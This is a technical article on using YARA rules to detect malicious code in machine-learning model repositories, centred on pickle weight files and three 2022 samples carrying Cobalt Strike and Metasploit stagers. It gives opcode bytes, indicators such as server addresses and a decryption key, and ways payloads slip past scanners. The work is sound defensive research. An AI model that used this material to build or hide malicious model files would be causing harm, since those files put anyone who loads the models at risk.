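# YARA rules for scanning AI model repositories: weight files, configuration files and loader scripts

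## YARA rules and the files in a model repository

YARA is a language for describing files by the byte patterns they contain, and an engine that checks files against those descriptions. Each description is called a rule and consists of a name, a set of patterns and a true-or-false condition on those patterns. A file matches the rule when the condition is true. Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products, published YARA on GitHub in 2013. Malware analysts have since used it to label samples and to search large collections for files related to a known sample.

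A model repository is a versioned folder on a hub, a site where people publish machine learning models for others to download. It holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration files, documentation and often program code. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with an account can add another, and attackers have already used model files to steal credentials and to open remote connections into victims' machines. Many security teams run YARA on other downloads, so scanning models with it is a natural step. Whether this works depends on what a rule can express and which files in a repository can cause code to run.

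### The parts of a rule

The rule below identifies GGUF files that contain a chat template, but a match is not a warning. GGUF is a weight format for running models on one's own computer. A chat template is a small program, written in the Jinja language, that turns a conversation into the model's input text.

```
rule GGUF_With_Chat_Template : inventory      // name, then a tag
{
    meta:                                     // notes for human readers
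        description = "GGUF weight file that carries a chat template"
        date = "2026-12-05"
    strings:                                  // the patterns
        $magic = { 47 47 55 46 }              // four raw bytes: "GGUF"
        $key   = "tokenizer.chat_template"    // plain text
        $loop  = /\{%-?\s{0,4}for message in/ // regular expression
    condition:                                // the test
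        filesize > 1MB and                    // skip stubs
        $magic at 0 and                       // file starts with "GGUF"
        $key and                              // the key is somewhere inside
        $loop in (@key[1]..@key[1] + 64KB)    // loop soon after the key
}
```

The tag after the colon lets an analyst filter the output. Entries under `meta` have no effect on matching, and VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule* notes that a condition cannot refer to them. Only the condition is required. A rule with no patterns is valid and can, for example, test only the file's size.

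Patterns can be hexadecimal bytes, text or regular expressions. Hexadecimal patterns suit binary headers and can include parts that vary. In these patterns, `??` matches any byte, `[4-6]` matches four to six arbitrary bytes, and parentheses enclose alternatives separated by a bar. Text patterns are case-sensitive unless the rule uses the `nocase` modifier. VirusTotal's *Text patterns* describes several other modifiers. With `wide`, the engine looks for text stored at two bytes per character, as in many Windows programs. With `fullword`, the pattern `domain` matches in "www.my-domain.com" but not in "www.mydomain.com". The `xor` modifier finds text XORed with a single-byte key, and `base64` finds Base64-encoded text.

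Regular expressions describe text that varies. The one in the example allows an optional hyphen and some spaces because template authors format their code differently. It still misses a template that contains `for m in messages`, and YARA won't warn the rule's author about the miss.

In the condition, `$magic at 0` is true only if the four bytes are at the start of the file. The same test can be written as a numeric comparison, `uint32(0) == 0x46554747`, where the bytes are reversed because `uint32` reads the lowest byte first. A bare `$key` is true if the text occurs anywhere. The last line uses `@key[1]`, the position of the key's first occurrence, and requires the regular expression to begin within 64 kilobytes after it. VirusTotal's *Rule conditions* also describes conditions that count matches. For example, `#key > 3` means more than three occurrences, and `2 of ($a, $b, $c)` means at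 least two of those patterns. Counting is useful against attackers who change some details of their files and keep others.

A module is a parser included with the engine that saves the rule author from working out positions by hand. When a rule imports a module, the module runs once on each scanned file and fills in named fields for the condition to use, as YARA's *Writing your own modules* explains. A rule about Windows programs can then test the number of sections without knowing where the file stores that number. The source code on Docs.rs' *yara-x 1.15.0* (spring 2026) registers modules for Windows, Linux, macOS and Android programs, for Chrome extensions and Windows shortcuts, and for helpers such as hashes and arithmetic, but none for pickle, safetensors, GGUF or ZIP. Anyone writing rules for model files therefore has to work with raw bytes and offsets, as in the example.

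### How the engine searches

VirusTotal scans with tens of thousands of rules at a time, and searching a file separately for each pattern would take far too long. YARA instead searches for atoms, which Alvarez (2025), in *Smarter is not always better*, defines as fixed fragments of up to four bytes that must appear in anything the pattern matches. For `tokenizer.chat_template`, the atom might be `chat`. When YARA compiles the rules, it combines the atoms of all patterns into an Aho-Corasick automaton, a tree of the atoms' bytes with shortcuts between branches. Adding patterns makes the tree bigger, but the scanner still reads the file only once, byte by byte. Its position in the tree tracks which atoms it could be partway through. If the next byte doesn't fit the current branch, the scanner follows a shortcut to another possible atom without going back in the file.

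The engine checks the full pattern wherever it finds an atom, then uses the results to evaluate the conditions. *YARA and YARA-X*, a Portland State University course page, advises putting quick tests such as header bytes and file size first in a condition, since evaluation stops once one part of an `and` fails. This saves less in a large rule set than in a single rule, because the engine searches once for all the rules.

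So speed depends on how rare the atoms are in the file being scanned. Alvarez describes a regular expression for a long run of base64 text ending in a zero byte. The original YARA extracted only one poor atom from it, the zero byte. The newer engine, YARA-X, took an apparently better approach and generated all 4,096 possible pairs of base64 characters. On one malware sample containing a huge base64 string, the original engine made 7,024 full checks and YARA-X made 815,359.

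Alvarez calls this a rare edge case, and for ordinary samples it probably is, but it is more of a problem for weight files. If the bytes of a 10-gigabyte weight file were random, a given four-byte atom would turn up by chance about twice. A given two-byte atom would turn up about 150,000 times, and the 4,096 pairs together would match at one position in sixteen, or more than 600 million times. Real weights are not uniformly random, so the true counts will differ, but a rule meant for weight files should contain at least four fixed and unusual bytes in a row.

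### From YARA to YARA-X

YARA-X is a complete rewrite of YARA in Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. VirusTotal's *YARA is dead, long live YARA-X* (May 2024) announced it with the goal of keeping 99% of existing rules working. One motive was speed on difficult rules. Another was security, because the original's complicated C code makes security holes more likely, a serious problem for a program whose job is to open hostile files. NewReleases' *YARA v4.5.5*, the notes for a late release of the original, lists fixes for an endless loop on corrupt Windows files and a memory overflow that a hand-crafted file of compiled rules could trigger.

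The first large user was VirusTotal itself, which moved two services to the new engine in December 2024. Livehunt applies customers' rules to files as they arrive, and Retrohunt applies them to archived files. Both services stop any scan after 90 seconds, which can cause it to miss a match. Alvarez (2024) reported that these timeouts affected roughly 2% of scanned files before the move and under 0.2% after it.

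YARA-X 1.0.0 was released on June 4, 2025. The original YARA entered maintenance mode the same day, which means it receives "only critical bug fixes and security patches" (Alvarez, 2025, *YARA-X is stable!*). New features appear only in YARA-X.

Whether YARA-X is faster than the original YARA depends on the version and the rules. In *YARA-X 1.0.0* (2025), VirusTotal promised scans "often 5–10× faster", but only for rules heavy in regular expressions and loops. With a broad everyday rule set, YARA-X was slower than the original until May 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *YARA-X just got faster*, ran the full YARA Forge collection, a public set of rules, over 500 random files from VirusTotal, about 24 gigabytes in all. The original took 48 seconds and YARA-X took 58. With a new implementation of the Aho-Corasick search, introduced in version 1.16.0, YARA-X took 26 seconds.

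Since then, YARA-X has had a release roughly every month. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded version 1.22.1 in its public security diary on October 31, 2026. The latest release of the original YARA is 4.6.0, from October 27, 2026.

Most old rules run unchanged on the new engine, YARA-X, but it rejects regular expressions that contain an unescaped opening brace, which the original YARA accepts. The Portland State page includes this in its list of incompatibilities. It matters for models because chat templates and JSON files are full of braces, which is why the example rule uses `\{`.

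### What a model repository contains

Early neural networks were almost pure data, because they consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could describe completely. Newer models often have parts that standard libraries don't include, such as a custom attention mechanism (the component that relates each word to the others), so the publisher ships Python code along with the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open model, came with a file called `configuration_deepseek.py` for this reason. Siddiq and colleagues found and analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. These are a small share of the millions available, but they include some of the most popular models.

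The table sorts the files usually found in a model repository by whether and when they can cause code to run on the user's machine. "Load" means the moment a program reads the model into memory. "Manual start" means a person has to launch something.

| File | What it holds | Can it cause code to run? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based weights (`.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt`, `.pkl`, `.joblib`) | Python objects, in the form of a small program that rebuilds them | Yes, unless the loader restricts what that program may call | Load |
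| Safetensors weights (`.safetensors`) | Numbers and a description of them | No | Never |
| GGUF weights (`.gguf`) | Metadata, a table of tensors (arrays of numbers) and the weights | Not through the weights; an embedded chat template does run | Each prompt |
| Keras models (`.keras`, older `.h5`) | Architecture, weights, training settings, sometimes Python bytecode | Yes, if bytecode is present and the loader accepts it | Load |
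| ONNX models (`.onnx`) | A graph of predefined operations and its parameters | Not by design | Never |
| TensorFlow SavedModel (a folder) | A graph of operations and its weights | Yes, some operations can reach files and the network | Each prompt |
| JSON configuration (`config.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`) | Settings | Not alone, but it can name Python code for the loader to import | Load |
| Chat template (`chat_template.jinja`, or a field in another file) | A Jinja program | Yes, within the limits the runtime sets | Each prompt |
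| Python modules (`modeling_*.py`, `configuration_*.py`, `hubconf.py`) | Program code for the model | Yes, once the user agrees to run the repository's code | Load |
| Setup and loader scripts (`setup.py`, `.sh`, `.bat`) | Program code | Yes | Manual start |
| Notebooks (`.ipynb`) | Text and runnable cells | Yes | Manual start, cell by cell |
| Dependency lists (`requirements.txt`) | Names of packages to install | Not alone, but the installer can run code from those packages | Manual start of the installer |

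No row has "download" in the last column because copying a file to disk doesn't run any code. However, the usual command in the `transformers` library, `from_pretrained`, downloads the files and loads them in one call, so a user who wants to scan a model before loading it has to separate the two steps.

Of the files in a repository, weight files vary most in format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) divides the formats into code-based and data-based. Code-based formats save program objects directly, while data-based formats describe the model in something like JSON, from which the loading library builds the objects. The main code-based format is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a program whose instructions can call any function on the machine, which makes the format both flexible and dangerous.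 PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning framework, reads its files through pickle but offers a setting, `weights_only=True`, that allows only number arrays and simple values.

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022. A safetensors file has a short JSON header with the name, type and position of each array, followed by the numbers, and contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. The format has become common enough that the PyTorch Foundation took it over as a hosted project in April 2026 (SecurityBrief New Zealand, *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, 2026). GGUF dates from 2023 and is used by programs such as llama.cpp that run models locally. A GGUF file holds everything a model needs, including text settings and usually the chat template, which runs as code even though the weights do not.

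Keras, a high-level library that works with TensorFlow, is harder to classify. Its current format is data-based, a ZIP archive with a JSON description inside. But Keras also allows Lambda layers, which wrap a Python function written by the model's author, and the archive stores that function as bytecode. Safe mode, which is on by default, blocks the function from loading. Digregorio and colleagues tested how well such protections hold in libraries that advertise them. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let a model file run an attacker's code, and some of these bypassed Keras's safe mode. Every "no" in the table therefore means "not by design", because a flaw in the loading software can still let a file run code, whatever its format.

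Sources also disagree about ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists it with pickle among the ways an attacker can inject code. Digregorio and colleagues describe it as purely data-based, with a graph that can contain only a limited set of predefined operations. Their description fits the format's design better, since an ONNX file has no place for arbitrary Python. But it can refer to other files for its data, and scanning only the main file will miss their contents.

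The user decides whether a repository's Python modules run. In `transformers`, the user allows this by setting `trust_remote_code=True`, and PyTorch Hub has a similar flag. The code then runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Setup scripts and notebooks have no such flag, and users run them by following instructions in the README.

### Where models differ from malware samples

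People first used YARA mostly on programs of a few megabytes, and they still write rules with that size in mind. Two of the sample rules on the Portland State University page require a small file, with `filesize < 2MB` in one and `filesize < 5MB` in the other. This is good practice for Windows malware, but such a rule can never match a weight file of several gigabytes, whatever the file contains. If a team runs its existing rules over a model folder and gets a clean result, the reason may be only that the files exceed the rules' size limits.

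Lifting the limit would not make scans impractically slow. At the rate in Alvarez's 2026 benchmark, a little under one gigabyte a second, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take about two and a half minutes. The problem is that the extra gigabytes are numeric data, which produces chance matches for short patterns, as the arithmetic above showed. Numeric data also makes entropy, a favourite test of malware analysts, less useful. Entropy measures how random a stretch of bytes looks on a scale from 0 to 8, and the course page gives 7 or more as a common sign that part of a program is compressed or encrypted. Harmless weights that a publisher has rounded to a few bits each, to save space, look much the same. Rules for weight files therefore work better when they search only the readable parts of the format. In a GGUF or safetensors file, these are at the beginning, which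 a range such as `in (0..64MB)` will usually cover.

Rules can also fail on archives, because YARA scans an archive's bytes without unpacking it. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive, and so are the weight files that current versions of PyTorch write, which contain a pickle file. PyTorch stores the members of its archive uncompressed, so a text pattern can still match. If somebody compresses those members, the text no longer appears in the bytes that YARA scans. The original project's README, in the copy at DragonFly BSD's *yara 4.1.1*, points users with `.zip` or `.tar` files to a separate tool.

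Nesting also changes how text looks. The same chat template can sit in a GGUF file as plain text and in `tokenizer_config.json` as a JSON string. Text that reads `message["role"]` in the GGUF copy reads `message[\"role\"]` in the JSON copy, where each line break is also written as the two characters `\n`. A text pattern copied from one will miss the other. The rule's author has to write both forms, or a program has to decode the JSON before YARA scans the text.

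Ordinary content can also look malicious. When Promptfoo ran its open-source model file scanner on real models from Hugging Face, it had to remove false positives (matches on harmless files) over several rounds. Some Keras settings for custom layers looked like injected code, and some GGUF metadata resembled suspicious strings.

The last difference is that an attack in a model repository can be spread across several files. A traditional malware sample is usually one file, and YARA is designed for that case, evaluating each rule on one file at a time. For example, a configuration file in a repository can name a Python module that imports a second module, which does the damage. The configuration file alone looks like thousands of legitimate ones. A YARA rule can require that another rule has matched, but only on the same file, so no single rule can check both that a configuration file points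 to a script and that the script downloads a program.

Siddiq and colleagues faced the same problem when they looked for dangerous code, since many repositories contain old scripts and utilities that nothing calls. They started with the files that a loader imports automatically and traced which other code could run at load time. Someone scanning with YARA can do a little of this with external variables, which are values that the calling program passes to the rules along with the file. The caller could read `config.json`, find the module it names, and scan that module with a variable set to true. A stricter rule can use the variable in its condition so that it matches a network download in a module that runs at load, but not the same line in an unused script.

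## Code hidden in pickle weight files: the Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit samples of 2022

*SafePickle* (2026) reports that 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face use pickle. Security researchers have demonstrated attacks through the format since at least 2011, but real-world examples were scarce until December 2022, when the security company HiddenLayer described three in *Pickle Files* (2022). These samples are simple by today's standards, and nearly everything a rule needs is visible in them, so they are useful for learning how pickle rules work and where they fail.

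### The pickle machine

Python loads a pickle with a small interpreter, the pickle machine, which runs the file's instructions, called opcodes, once each in order. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, according to *Never a dill moment*, the article in which the security consultancy Trail of Bits introduced its pickle analysis tool, Fickling. The machine has a stack, where each instruction leaves its result for the next, and a memo, a numbered store for items that the file will need again.

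An opcode is a single byte, and some opcodes have data after them. These are the ones that matter for a rule:

| Opcode | Byte | Data after it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTO | `80` | Version number | States which version of the format the file uses |
| GLOBAL | `63` (the letter c) | Module name, newline, function name, newline | Imports the function and puts it on the stack |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | `8C` | One length byte, then text | Puts a short text on the stack |
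| BINUNICODE | `58` (the letter X) | Four length bytes, then text | Puts a longer text on the stack |
| BINPUT | `71` (the letter q) | A memo number | Saves the top item in the memo under that number |
| MEMOIZE | `94` | None | Saves the top item under the next free number |
| STACK_GLOBAL | `93` | None | Takes two texts off the stack, a module name and a function name, and imports the function |
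| TUPLE1 | `85` | None | Wraps the top item as a list of one argument |
| REDUCE | `52` (the letter R) | None | Takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and leaves the result |
| STOP | `2E` (a full stop) | None | Ends the program; the top item is the loaded object |

GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE let Python save objects of any class. To restore a date, for example, the machine imports the date class and calls it with the saved year, month and day. It can import and call `exec`, the built-in function that runs any text as Python code, in the same way, so an attacker only has to supply a script as the argument. Trail of Bits notes that importing alone can also be dangerous, because Python runs a module's code when importing it.

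A pickle's protocol version determines how an import appears on disk. Protocols 0 to 3 use GLOBAL, which holds the module and object names in one instruction. From protocol 4 on, Python pushes the two names as separate strings and combines them with STACK_GLOBAL. Both forms are in circulation because PyTorch still writes protocol 2 by default, while Python now defaults to protocol 4 or later.

### The three samples

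All three files import `exec` from Python's `builtins` module and call it on a script. Each script puts shellcode, which is raw machine code, into the memory of the running Python process and starts it. The shellcode is a stager, a small program that connects to the attacker's server to fetch a larger one.

The Cobalt Strike sample dates from January 2022 and uses pickle protocol 3. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulated attacks that criminals also use heavily. The script calls Windows functions through `ctypes`, Python's interface to compiled libraries: `VirtualAlloc` to reserve memory, `RtlMoveMemory` to copy the shellcode into it and `CreateThread` to run it. The server's address, 121.199.68[.]210, is inside the shellcode, which the attacker wrote as escaped text and encoded in Base64 twice. YARA's `base64` modifier handles only one layer of Base64, so a rule that searches for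 the address would miss the file.

The Mythic sample appeared in July 2022 and uses protocol 4. Its script is almost the same, and its shellcode is another Cobalt Strike stager. HiddenLayer named the sample after Mythic, an open-source attack framework, because other researchers had linked the server, 43.142.60[.]207, to that framework. A month after the sample appeared, Mythic gained a module that wraps its own agent in a pickled model.

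The Metasploit sample appeared in mid-November 2022 and again uses protocol 3. Metasploit is an open-source toolkit for penetration testing. The injection code is encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, so names such as `VirtualAlloc` do not appear in the file. The decryption step is still readable, including the key, `hello_i_4m_cc_12`. The file was named `favicon.ico`, the usual name for a website's icon, so a scanner that picks files by extension would have skipped it.

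HiddenLayer could not confirm that anyone had used the files in an attack. It argued against the idea that they were innocent research because the servers had also appeared in other malware. That evidence is only suggestive, since penetration testers also run Cobalt Strike servers. The files' purpose hardly matters to someone writing a rule, because a weight file that injects machine code doesn't belong in a model folder in either case.

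### From the bytes to a rule

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) gives a disassembly with exact positions for a similar file, a PyTorch model that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in February 2023. Its payload only displayed a warning that the computer was compromised, so it was probably a test. With the raw bytes written out, the malicious program begins like this:

```
 0   80 04                            PROTO 4
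 2   95 24 06 00 00 00 00 00 00       FRAME 1572 (length of the next block)
11   8C 08 62 75 69 6C 74 69 6E 73    SHORT_BINUNICODE "builtins"
21   94                               MEMOIZE
22   8C 04 65 78 65 63                SHORT_BINUNICODE "exec"
28   94                               MEMOIZE
29   93                               STACK_GLOBAL
30   94                               MEMOIZE
```

The script comes next as one long string, followed by TUPLE1 and REDUCE. Python's `pickletools` module prints such listings for any pickle. The documentation page *pickletools.rst* recommends the module for untrusted files because it doesn't execute them, unlike the similar command `python -m pickle`.

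The obvious pattern is the nineteen bytes from position 11 to position 29:

```
$rigid = { 8C 08 62 75 69 6C 74 69 6E 73 94 8C 04 65 78 65 63 94 93 }
```

This pattern is already much better than searching for the words alone. The byte `04` before `exec` gives the length of the text, so the pattern ignores "execute" and "executor". The final `93` requires an import, whereas the words alone could be part of a sentence. The pattern matches this file and the Mythic sample.

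The rigid pattern is also brittle. Both `94` bytes are MEMOIZE instructions, which save the two names for reuse, but this file never reuses them. Python's `pickletools.optimize()` function removes such unused instructions, as Real Python describes. After this ordinary clean-up, the file would do the same thing, but the pattern would no longer match. An extra instruction between the names has the same effect. Replacing each `94` with the gap `[0-8]` allows for both changes.

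Wider gaps help only up to a point. In protocol 4, Python may write a module's name once and fetch it from the memo for later imports. If a file imports something harmless from `builtins` early on and `exec` much later, the two names can be thousands of bytes apart. A gap wide enough to span that distance would also let the rule match pairs of unrelated strings.

Even with gaps, the pattern misses the Cobalt Strike and Metasploit samples. In protocol 3 the same import is a letter c followed by two lines of text:

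```
63 62 75 69 6C 74 69 6E 73 0A 65 78 65 63 0A      c builtins ⏎ exec ⏎
```

There are no length bytes and no `93`, so this form needs a pattern of its own. Protocols 0 to 2 add a further variation, because for compatibility with Python 2 they write the module under its old name, `__builtin__`. A rule for all of these, with `eval` (a close relative of `exec`) added, looks like this:

```
rule Pickle_Imports_Exec_Or_Eval : behaviour
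{
    meta:
        description = "Pickle that imports exec or eval from Python's built-ins"
    strings:
        // protocols 4 and 5: two texts joined by STACK_GLOBAL
        $stack = { 8C 08 62 75 69 6C 74 69 6E 73        // "builtins"
                   [0-8]
                   8C 04 ( 65 78 65 63 | 65 76 61 6C )  // "exec" or "eval"
                   [0-8]
                   93 }
        // protocols 0 to 3: GLOBAL and two lines of text
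        $global = /c(builtins|__builtin__)\n(exec|eval)\n/
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

The condition leaves out several tests that a malware analyst would add by habit. It sets no size limit, for the reason given earlier. It also doesn't require the file to start with `80`, because protocols 0 and 1 have no PROTO instruction and current PyTorch files are ZIP archives with the pickle somewhere inside. Requiring the pattern to be at position 11 would be even worse. In November 2022 someone uploaded two small PyTorch models that open a remote shell to VirusTotal. HiddenLayer found the malicious import at position 392 of the pickle in both, in the middle of the model's ordinary data.

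The rule does not require REDUCE, the opcode that makes the call, after the import of `exec`. The script sits between the import and the call, and its length varies from file to file (1,541 bytes in the February 2023 model), so the rule would have to allow a very large gap. Requiring the call would also add little, because although an import alone runs nothing from `exec`, a weight file has no good reason to import it.

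### HiddenLayer's published rule

HiddenLayer announced a set of YARA rules for pickle files along with the three samples and put the rules in a public Bitbucket repository. Two weeks earlier, three of its researchers had printed one such set in full, called `Pickle.yara`, in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022), as a defence against the attack they demonstrated there. Its public rule, `MaliciousPickle`, uses the results of four private rules, which produce no output of their own. It matches when a file looks like a pickle and also contains signs of a dangerous import.

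To detect the import, the rule looks for a module name followed closely by a function name. After `builtins`, for example, it searches up to 20 bytes ahead for `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `open`. This window covers both ways of writing an import, which would otherwise need separate patterns. `exec` starts 9 bytes after the start of `builtins` in protocol 3 and 11 bytes after it in protocol 4. All three 2022 samples match, but the window makes the rule less precise. The rule has no length bytes to go by, so it counts "evaluate" as `eval`. It also measures only from the first `builtins` in the file, so if that one belongs to a harmless import, the rule misses a dangerous one further down.

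The rule identifies a pickle mainly by checking that the file's first byte is `80` and its last is STOP. This works for a bare pickle but fails for a PyTorch archive unless someone extracts the pickle first. It also fails for PyTorch's older format, which stores several pickles in a row followed by the raw weights, so the file can end in any byte.

Wickens and colleagues knew about the older format and wrote a separate private rule for it. Files in this format carry a ten-byte identifying number, and the rule looks for that number in two byte orders. Unfortunately neither is the order in which pickle stores it. Pickle writes large integers with the lowest byte first:

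```
in the file:                          6C FC 9C 46 F9 20 6A A8 50 19
Pickle.yara, "big" version:           19 50 A8 6A 20 F9 46 9C FC 6C
Pickle.yara, "little" version:        50 19 6A A8 F9 20 9C 46 6C FC
```

The rule's little-endian version is the big-endian one with each pair of bytes swapped, so this part of the rule, as printed, can't recognise a real file in the older format. The February 2023 model is in that format. Its creator put 1,583 bytes of malicious pickle in front of an ordinary model, so the malicious code runs first and the model then loads as usual. Although `builtins` and `exec` are where `MaliciousPickle` would search for them, the rule misses the file unless the file's last byte happens to be `2E`. Testing the rule on one harmless file in the older format would have exposed the mistake, and anyone who copies a public rule should run at least that test.

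Public YARA rules for pickle files have remained scarce since 2022. Signature-base, a long-running collection by the malware researcher Florian Roth, contains 6,103 rules according to abuse.ch's *YARA Rule Repository*. YARA Forge gathers rules from many repositories and sorts them into Core, Extended and Full sets by quality and expected false positives. Rules written specifically for pickle are hard to find in either collection, though their general rules may still match a pickle file if its payload is readable.

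Reports from security companies tend to give indicators instead of YARA rules. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes a Hugging Face account with several malicious PyTorch files and lists their names, sizes, hashes and server addresses, but includes no YARA rule. The hashes match only exact copies, while the contents of the files would support a broader rule. Two of the files are 495 bytes long and contain a readable shell command that downloads a script with `curl`, or with `wget` if that fails, and pipes it into a shell.

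### A harmless PyTorch pickle

A rule has to stay silent on ordinary models, and an ordinary PyTorch pickle looks more suspicious than one might expect. The following is the start of the pickle for a single harmless layer with a weight array and a bias array:

```
 0   PROTO 2
 2   GLOBAL "collections" "OrderedDict"
27   BINPUT 0
29   EMPTY_TUPLE
30   REDUCE
31   BINPUT 1
33   MARK
34   BINUNICODE "weight"
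45   BINPUT 2
47   GLOBAL "torch._utils" "_rebuild_tensor_v2"
```

By position 30 the file has already imported and called `OrderedDict`, a kind of dictionary, to create an empty one that will hold the arrays. It then calls `_rebuild_tensor_v2` once for each array, each time creating another empty dictionary to pass as an argument. Each of these calls uses a REDUCE instruction, so a model with 200 arrays contains more than 400 of them, all harmless.

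A rule that tests only for REDUCE can't distinguish malicious models from safe ones. It would match every PyTorch model and most other files, because the opcode is the single byte `52`, the letter R, which also appears in layer names and by chance in weights. In HiddenLayer's listing for the remote-shell models of November 2022, the REDUCE at position 376 belongs to the ordinary model data and the one at position 479 launches the shell. Only the function the machine imported beforehand distinguishes them.

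STACK_GLOBAL is no better as a sign of malice. Doyensec's *Reversing Pickles with r2pickledec* (2023), a guide to a pickle decompiler, shows the opcode importing `CaseInsensitiveDict`, a dictionary class from a popular web library. The bytes have the same structure as those of the `exec` import: `8C`, a length, a text and `94`, then a second sequence of the same form, then `93`.

`Pickle_Imports_Exec_Or_Eval` doesn't match the harmless layer, since it contains neither `exec` nor `eval`. `MaliciousPickle` doesn't match it either, but would give false positives on other models. One of its patterns is meant to find the Windows version of the `system` function, which runs shell commands. It matches `nt`, then one to four bytes that are not underscores, then `system`. The phrase "management system" fits this pattern, so a pickled text classifier with that phrase in its vocabulary would match `MaliciousPickle`.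 So would any pickle that contains "pip install".

A person needs to review even a correct match, because the import alone doesn't show whether the code is harmful. JFrog's *PyTorch model with embedded malicious code*, a reference page by a software supply-chain company, notes that authors often bundle setup code with their models, for example to set environment variables. If an author does this through `exec`, the rule will correctly match, because the file runs code when someone loads it.

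### Lists of dangerous functions

The new rule misses the remote-shell models, which also reveals its main weakness. These models call `os.system`, which Python saves under the name of the module that actually contains it, `posix` on Linux and macOS and `nt` on Windows. Those names are easy to add, and `MaliciousPickle` already has them, but the rule would also need the functions of the `subprocess` module, which start other programs, and any others in Python's standard library that can run code. While preparing their demonstration, Wickens and colleagues found that Fickling recognised injected calls to `exec`, `eval` and `system`, so they searched the standard library for another function that runs code. They found one that Fickling did not flag, reported it, and added it to their rule.

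The list of functions a malicious pickle can call is open-ended once it includes packages outside the standard library. Large Python packages contain helper functions that evaluate text as code, start a program or load another file, usually for ordinary internal purposes. A pickle can call one of these helpers instead of `exec` if the package is installed on the victim's machine, as scientific packages nearly always are, and the import then looks like part of a numerical library.

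Picklescan, which checks pickles against such a list, has had this problem repeatedly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71365* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that versions before 0.0.33 missed an evaluation function in a widely used numerical library. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025) describes a more general flaw, in which Picklescan compared full module names with its list, so dangerous code reachable under a related name could pass. Both have been fixed, but such fixes only add entries or loosen a comparison, and new libraries keep bringing new functions.

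Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* therefore describes an allowlist, which now lets Fickling permit imports known to be safe and block all others. An allowed import must offer no way to run code, read or change an object's attributes, obtain other Python objects, or start another round of loading. An allowlist would be impractical for Python programs in general, which import thousands of different things, but models are far more uniform. Trail of Bits looked at 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, and most of them used the same few imports. In the company's own test, the list blocked every malicious file and wrongly blocked about 1% of clean ones, though the company had made the malicious files by injecting payloads into clean ones and used no samples from real attackers.

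A list of permitted imports needs maintenance, because it blocks any model with a new helper class, even a harmless one, until somebody reviews the class. That is an annoyance, but it is safer than a list of dangerous imports, where a missing entry lets a bad model in.

YARA can't really copy this approach, because it has no pickle module to list a file's imports and so can't check that all of them belong to the permitted set. A rule can detect particular imports but can't confirm that there are no others. Every YARA rule about imports is therefore a list of dangerous functions, and it misses any that its author left out.

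### What an opcode scanner does differently

An opcode scanner reads the pickle one instruction at a time without running it. Because it tracks where each instruction begins, it can distinguish a `93` opcode from a `93` inside a string. It can also identify which strings STACK_GLOBAL will use. *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, Picklescan's PyPI page, shows the tool scanning a demonstration model on Hugging Face and printing `global import '__builtin__ eval' FOUND`. Picklescan opens PyTorch's ZIP archives automatically, and its exit codes are 0 for a clean scan, 1 for a detection and 2 for a failed scan.

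Fickling goes further and reconstructs an equivalent Python program from the pickle file. It uses its own version of the pickle machine, which tracks what each instruction would do but never calls the imported functions. For a test file into which Trail of Bits had injected a harmless print command, the reconstruction begins with a line that assigns the result of `eval('print("Hello World!")')` to a variable. An analyst can read this without knowing any pickle opcodes. Because Fickling also tracks the memo, it can resolve an import no matter how far apart its two names are.

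ModelScan, from the company Protect AI, grew out of Picklescan, also covers Keras and TensorFlow formats, and ranks its findings from low to critical. For pickles, both tools work through the opcodes and trace the two strings that belong to each STACK_GLOBAL, according to a security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025). This is more than Protect AI's *ModelScan* describes. It says the tool reads a file "one byte at a time just like a string, looking for code signatures", which would be similar to YARA's approach.

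The same advisory reports an error in their tracing that could let a malicious pickle pass as clean. This is the characteristic risk of opcode scanners, because they have to imitate Python's own loader. If a scanner resolves an instruction's reference differently from the loader, it analyzes a different program from the one that will run. Byte patterns don't depend on imitating the loader. They can still miss a malicious file, but mostly for different reasons, which is a decent argument for running both kinds of check.

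### What YARA adds

For the question "which functions does this pickle call?", an opcode scanner is simply the better tool. But its answer for all three of the 2022 samples would be the same, `builtins exec`, and it would be the same again for a careless author's setup code. To find out what kind of attack it is, one has to look at the argument, and this is the sort of text YARA rules describe well:

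```
rule Python_Injects_Shellcode : behaviour
{
    strings:
        $lib    = "ctypes.windll.kernel32"
        $alloc  = "VirtualAlloc"
        $copy   = "RtlMoveMemory"
        $thread = "CreateThread"
        $popen  = "subprocess.Popen" base64
    condition:
        all of ($lib, $alloc, $copy, $thread) or $popen
}
```

The four Windows names match the Cobalt Strike and Mythic samples. The last pattern is for the February 2023 model, whose script is Base64-encoded once and ends by starting another program through `subprocess.Popen`. This is not strictly shellcode injection, so in production it should have its own rule. Neither pattern matches the Metasploit sample, because it is encrypted. An indicator rule with the text `hello_i_4m_cc_12` detects that file until its author changes the key. Such rules don't last, but while they work, a match identifies the file's family and gives an incident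 responder somewhere to start.

When HiddenLayer published its roundup, no antivirus engine on VirusTotal detected any of the files in it, so YARA rules were clearly needed.

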